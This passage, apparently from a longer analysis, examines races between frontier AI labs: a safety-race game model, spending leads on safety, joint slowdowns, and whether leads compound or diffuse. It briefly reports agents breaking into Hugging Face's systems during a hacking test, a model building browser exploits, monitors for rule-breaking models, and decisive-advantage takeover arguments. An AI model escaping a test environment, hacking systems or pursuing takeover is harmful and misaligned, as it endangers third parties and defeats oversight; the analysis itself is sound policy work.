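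c − s

wins, so every bit of safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

The solution is the set of choices from which no team would want to depart on its own. It depends on what the teams know:

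- If nobody knows any team's capability, all n teams choose s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own, it chooses s = c / (n × e − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum.

| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
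|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column. A disaster is less likely when capability varies more between teams, because the leader is then usually far enough ahead to take some safety precautions. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. For example, with two teams, a μ of 1 and full information, cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

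The surprising result is that information about rivals makes teams less safe. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows its rival is close behind chooses only as much as its lead allows. By this logic, public rankings such as the ECI could be slightly harmful, since labs can use them to see how close the race is. But labs would know much about each other's public models anyway, and outsiders need the same information to hold labs to account.

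Several of the model's assumptions don't fit the market of 2026. It assumes a single race that one team wins for good, whereas first place has changed hands many times and labs that lose it keep selling. It assumes that only the winner's safety matters, although a careless lab in fifth place can also do harm. It also assumes that safety always slows a lab down, but neglecting safety can slow it down more. In July, for example, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. The model would be much better suited to a race to build an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up.

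### Spending a lead on safety

The formula for full information implies that a leader that regards its rival's victory as a disaster can use all of its lead for safety work, but no more. Some safety researchers want labs to do this deliberately. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a version in which the leading company gives up much of its lead to make its AI safe. It would stop building more capable models at a dangerous point, use its staff and its best model to study the problem, and resume before a rival reached the same point.

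The time available is

usable time = internal lead − margin the lab wants to keep

Suppose a lab wants to stay at least 30 days ahead of its rivals. An internal lead of 150 days, roughly Anthropic's over OpenAI by the dates above, leaves 120 days for testing, while a lead of 48 days leaves 18. The lab also has to guess its lead, because it can see when a rival releases a model but not when the rival's staff began using it. If the guess could be off by a month either way, a lab that thinks it has a 48-day lead can't safely plan to use any of it for testing.

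Postponing a release sets a lab back less than pausing development. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 60 days and tests each one for 90 days before release, while it trains the next. Customers still get a new model every 60 days, and each arrives 90 days after it was finished. If the lab instead stops all training for 30 days with every model, it needs 90 days per model and falls another 30 days behind each time. A lab with several models in progress can therefore test each one for a long time before release without slowing development. Precautions set it back much more when the danger lies in training the model or using it internally, because the lab then has to stop the work itself.

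OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was of this more expensive kind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of the model's hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate the computers on which models run their own code, cut more of them off from the internet and build monitors that alert staff when a model appears to break a rule. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

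How much of its lead OpenAI gave up is unclear, because OpenAI moved most of the computing power freed from Astra to other models.

Safety work can also use up a lead gradually. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a lab's progress depended entirely on running such models, and it had no spare chips, five months of work would take six. A rival without monitoring would then take a year to close a two-month lead. In practice the loss should be smaller, because much of a lab's computing goes to other work.

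A few weeks are enough to repair known weaknesses, as OpenAI did, or to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did. They are unlikely to be enough for a research problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. If making a model safe requires solving such a problem, a lab would have to start the research long before it takes the lead, or get its rivals to wait too.

### Attempts to slow down together

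Many of the people who build these models want that option. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had more than 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

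The letter calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. It does not call for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to a government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose each of two labs gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 1 if it slows down alone. Each does better by racing, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1, so both end up with 2. An enforceable agreement to slow down would give each lab 3.

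The agreement can be enforced only if someone notices when a lab breaks it. Release dates are little help, because a lab can train a model and use it for months before releasing it. Anthropic has accepted part of a solution. As Mowshowitz reads its share filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down alone, because it thinks the rest of the plan is worthless unless the whole industry takes part.

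This position is easier to defend for long pauses than for short ones. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is typically two to four months, so a year's pause would put Anthropic far behind and might not make anyone safer. A pause of a few weeks would set it back much less, and Anthropic has already shown with Mythos Preview that it will delay a release on its own. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, perhaps to reassure investors. If so, the filing may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

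An agreement among American labs alone would have its own time limit, because in the summer of 2026 the best Chinese models were four to six months behind the frontier. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, they would catch up in about that time. They might also slow down, since followers learn a lot from the leaders' releases, but an American government could hardly count on that. This is presumably why the letter asks for an international effort.

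Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions a White House plan from August to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would test models from across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the proposal.

Vetting all American labs equally would leave the gaps between them unchanged. If each had to wait 30 more days, the extra days would cancel out in the formula. No lab could gain by skipping tests, which is a strong argument for equal vetting. But Chinese models would appear a month closer to the public frontier. Kimi K3's lag at release, for example, would have been 3.4 months instead of 4.4.

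Siegler also reports that cynics say the labs' new caution is meant to keep out smaller competitors, save money before they sell shares, or hide a shortage of computing power. The possibility that labs want to keep out competitors is a good reason to watch how any vetting rule treats small developers. A shortage of computing power could explain Anthropic's caution, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left its largest training run on hold while it had chips available for other work.

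A more serious objection is that vetting before release comes too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applies only when a model is sold would not have covered them. Such a rule could even make matters worse if it kept the strongest models inside the labs for longer, where their developers can use them but few outsiders can examine them.

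## Forecasting whether leads will shrink or grow

AI that helps with AI research could make leads grow, because the lab with the best internal model could do research faster, build a better model sooner and pull further ahead each time. But diffusion, the spread of new methods and abilities to other labs, could be so quick that followers stay close however fast the leader moves. In 2026 the evidence favors diffusion among the top three labs. The lag in months between those labs and everyone else has stayed about the same while progress has sped up, so the gap in ability has probably grown.

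### Bostrom's argument and the replies

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave the classic reason to care about a short lead. The first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a technological or other advantage to dominate the world. Whether it would depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the lead. If a machine goes from human-level ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project three months ahead has won before its nearest rival starts. If the same change takes 20 years, a three-month lead hardly matters, because several projects will be going through the change at the same time.

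Bostrom thought one project might win even without such a fast change, because progress should accelerate after a "crossover", when an AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) replied that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast.

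In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that any one project is small compared with the world economy. A team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed that a very fast and surprising jump could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The labs have grown a lot since then. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $65 billion, would need to grow only about 150-fold to reach the size of that hypothetical team.

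Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress could let one project win. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world, and that none did because the others were nearly as advanced. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years. At 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be about four months.

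Kokotajlo describes the opposing view that progress will be continuous and will spread through trade and theft, so rivals will always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner and could band together against it. A related objection is that one project can't out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers that it may not have to, since a leader can use everyone else's published discoveries and keep its own secret. But the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more.

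It also requires much faster progress than anyone has measured. For a three-month lead to equal 30 years of progress at the earlier pace, technology in general, not just AI, would have to advance 120 times as fast as before.

### Multiplying the lag by the speed

The two forces can be compared with one formula:

gap, in months of progress at the old pace = lag in months × research speed

Research speed is given as a multiple of the old pace. The formula assumes that the follower repeats everything the leader did, including its speed-up, one lag later. The last column converts the gap into ECI points using the old pace of 14 points a year.

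| Research speed | Lag | Gap at the old pace | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 3 months | 3.5 |
| 4 times | 3 months | 12 months | 14 |
| 4 times | 1.5 months | 6 months | 7 |
| 4 times | 3 weeks | 3 months | 3.5 |

If research becomes four times as fast and the lag stays at three months, the follower will be behind by what used to be a year of progress. Even if the lag halves, the gap in ability will be twice as large as before. The lag has to shrink to about three weeks to keep the gap the same.

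AI could plausibly halve the lag because it speeds up only part of the work of catching up. Suppose a follower needs a month to work out what the leader did, a month to reproduce it, and a month to train and test its own model. If AI makes the first two steps four times as fast and leaves the third unchanged, the lag falls from three months to one and a half. If the follower has weaker AI that only doubles the speed of those two steps, the lag falls to two months.

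If the follower never gets the speed-up, however, the gap never stops growing. Every three months, the leader pulls ahead by another nine months of progress at the old pace. A lead can compound like this only if the leader's methods don't spread.

### Evidence that leads are compounding

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. At those speeds, a three-month lead equals about four to nine months of progress at the old pace. METR's evaluators found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

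Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone don't clearly show the acceleration. Without the unreleased models, the data fit a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos Preview. So if a lead starts to compound, public rankings will probably show it late.

Doubling progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. If each normally provides half the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on two inputs:

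speed of software progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of research with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates the increase at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure of about 12.

The shrinking supply of easy ideas also limits compounding. Cotra's argument implies that AI has to keep adding more labor to hold the new pace. If that labor stopped growing, the leader would slow down while followers could still copy its earlier discoveries.

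The same formula implies that a lab that matched the leader in researchers but had a quarter of its computing power for experiments would improve its software half as fast. If AI agents did nearly all the research, labor would depend on chips too, and the lab would improve its software only a quarter as fast.

US export rules restrict Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, and since November they have also required licenses for chips in overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power. The best Chinese labs have so far kept up with many fewer chips, probably in part by renting some abroad. The tighter rules make renting harder, but their effect won't show until labs release models trained under them.

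The lead over open-weight models, measured in ECI points, has already widened. GPT-5 came out five points ahead of the best open-weight model in August 2025, and Fable 5 came out 11 points ahead in June 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 came out almost 17 points above Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July. Newer open-weight models have probably narrowed that gap. At their usual pace of about 14 points a year, they would have reached 162 by November, about 12 points behind Fable 5.2. The lag in time has stayed at roughly four to seven months since the start of 2026, close to the constant-lag case in the table.

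Fable 5.2's score above Epoch AI's earlier trend is consistent with compounding, but it is only one data point. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, considers another explanation for that model's jump, that Anthropic trained it with more computing power than it usually uses. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's progress could soon slow again, and a rival with enough chips could make the same jump.

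### Evidence that abilities are spreading

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and it scored level with or just behind Fable on the ECI. Google cut its lag from over seven months to six weeks with one release in October, after Anthropic had supposedly been moving at double speed for a year. If Anthropic's lead had been compounding strongly over that period, neither rival should have been able to get this close. Both companies have enormous computing power, though, so their success is weak evidence of what a smaller lab could do.

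Dangerous abilities are also spreading beyond the top labs. Bogaart and colleagues report an Epoch AI experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and GLM-5.3 worked backward from such fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and let a webpage read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

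METR's November update on public models gives a reason to expect people to keep doing part of AI research, at least for now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's "time horizons" chart, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

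Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can quickly check whether a research direction was a good one. As long as people have to choose the directions, their time limits how fast a leading lab can advance. The labs' internal models, which the update did not cover, may be less weak at judging directions.

In the original version of the update's chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, so a leader three months ahead could handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its follower could. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift each model's horizon by a factor of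 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon.

Theft could shorten a lag much faster than imitation could. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, unless the labs deliberately slow down, AI will become so good at research in 2027 that a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and maybe its weights. Theft would nearly eliminate the lag at first, but the thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale and build the next one.

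### How earlier forecasts have done

Several people have already made forecasts that test these ideas.

| Forecast | Terms | Standing on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, about June 2026 | An open-weight model draws level with the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index on December 3, 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, June 2, 2026 | "Many" other companies have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months | Two so far, open until June 2, 2027 |
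| FutureSearch, November 2026 | An OpenAI model leads on more than half of major benchmarks for four weeks, with a 10% chance by January 15, 2027 | Open |
| State of AI Report, October 2025 | A Chinese lab takes first place on a major leaderboard within a year | Missed |

Dborin's trend line missed by a wide margin. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report, lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, as the best Chinese open-weight model in October. It scored 46 points, against 58 for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had scored about 47 on the same version of the index, so the open-weight record was at least three months behind. In November the top three models were all closed and scored 61 to 65 points. Dborin had offered the date half in jest, and the flat five-month average across separate benchmarks has been the better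 forecast.

Anthropic's forecast is hard to score because Anthropic didn't define "many" or "Mythos-class". If the standard is Fable 5's ECI score, OpenAI matched it after three months and Google after four and a half. Two companies are not many, but both reached that score before the six-month mark. Anthropic was mainly worried that someone would release such a model without safeguards against misuse, so the relevant measure is how well open-weight models can hack. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If open-weight models improve as fast on that index as on Epoch's main one, they will match Mythos Preview around the turn of the year.

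The forecasting group Sentinel expected much the same. In April, its forecasters' average estimate of when an open model would reach Mythos level was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. That looks low, because Kimi K3 was less than three points short of 160 in July, a gap of about ten weeks at the usual pace of progress.

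FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, gives OpenAI a 25% chance of taking a broad lead by mid-June 2027, with a median date of March 31, 2028. It gives at least a 10% chance that OpenAI never takes such a lead. FutureSearch made the forecast just before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. That model probably won't meet the forecast's criteria for a broad lead, because it ranks second on the Artificial Analysis index and SemiAnalysis calls it bad at software engineering.

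All 12 OpenAI models that took first place on the ECI between GPT-4 and June 2026 held it for at least 28 days. This suggests that the four-week condition is not the severe hurdle FutureSearch infers from how often rivals release models. Leading on most benchmarks at once is probably the harder condition, since each of the top three labs is strongest at something different. OpenAI's caution is another obstacle. FutureSearch notes that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results on alignment tests.

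State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* sets a fairly strict test, requiring a Chinese model to come first on a broad leaderboard, rather than on one kind of task, and to stay visible after routine updates. No Chinese lab had met this test by October 2026, when *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) found Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

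The case for expecting a Chinese leader rested partly on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which described a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The same chapter says the gap between closed and open-weight models has reopened, at 3.3%. Gaps of nearly the same size can't support such different conclusions.

Forecasters have so far overestimated the labs behind the top three, but they have underestimated how much AI would speed up research inside labs. Lifland and colleagues now read METR's estimate as meaning that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even their most aggressive model gave that less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

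### Indicators to watch

The gap in points and the lag in months are most informative together. If the lag holds steady while the gap in points grows, followers still take the same time to reach the leader's past scores, but they are further behind its current abilities. A single release can cut a lag by several months, as Kimi K3 did, so a change needs to last at least two or three releases before it counts as a trend. The thresholds below are rough judgments.

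| Indicator | Latest reading | Would favor compounding | Would favor diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's gap over the best open-weight model, in ECI points | About 12 in November (estimate) | Above 15 | Below 8 |
| Backward lag of new open-weight models | 4.4 months in July | More than 6 months | Less than 2 months |
| Time for another lab to match a new ECI record | About a week for Fable 5.2, if the two models are tied | More than 4 months | A few weeks, several times in a row |
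| Speed-up of progress inside the labs | About 2 times at Anthropic | Above 3 times at one lab only | Similar speed-ups at several labs |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None | One lab's internal models succeed long before public ones | Public models from several labs succeed at about the same time |
| Chinese labs' lag under the tighter export rules | 4 to 6 months in summer 2026 | More than 8 months by late 2027 | No change |

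The speed-up inside the labs would give the earliest warning, but outsiders have an estimate only for Anthropic. METR would have to study OpenAI or Google in the same way to show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or all three are speeding up together. Another signal is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company meets if progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic says in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.
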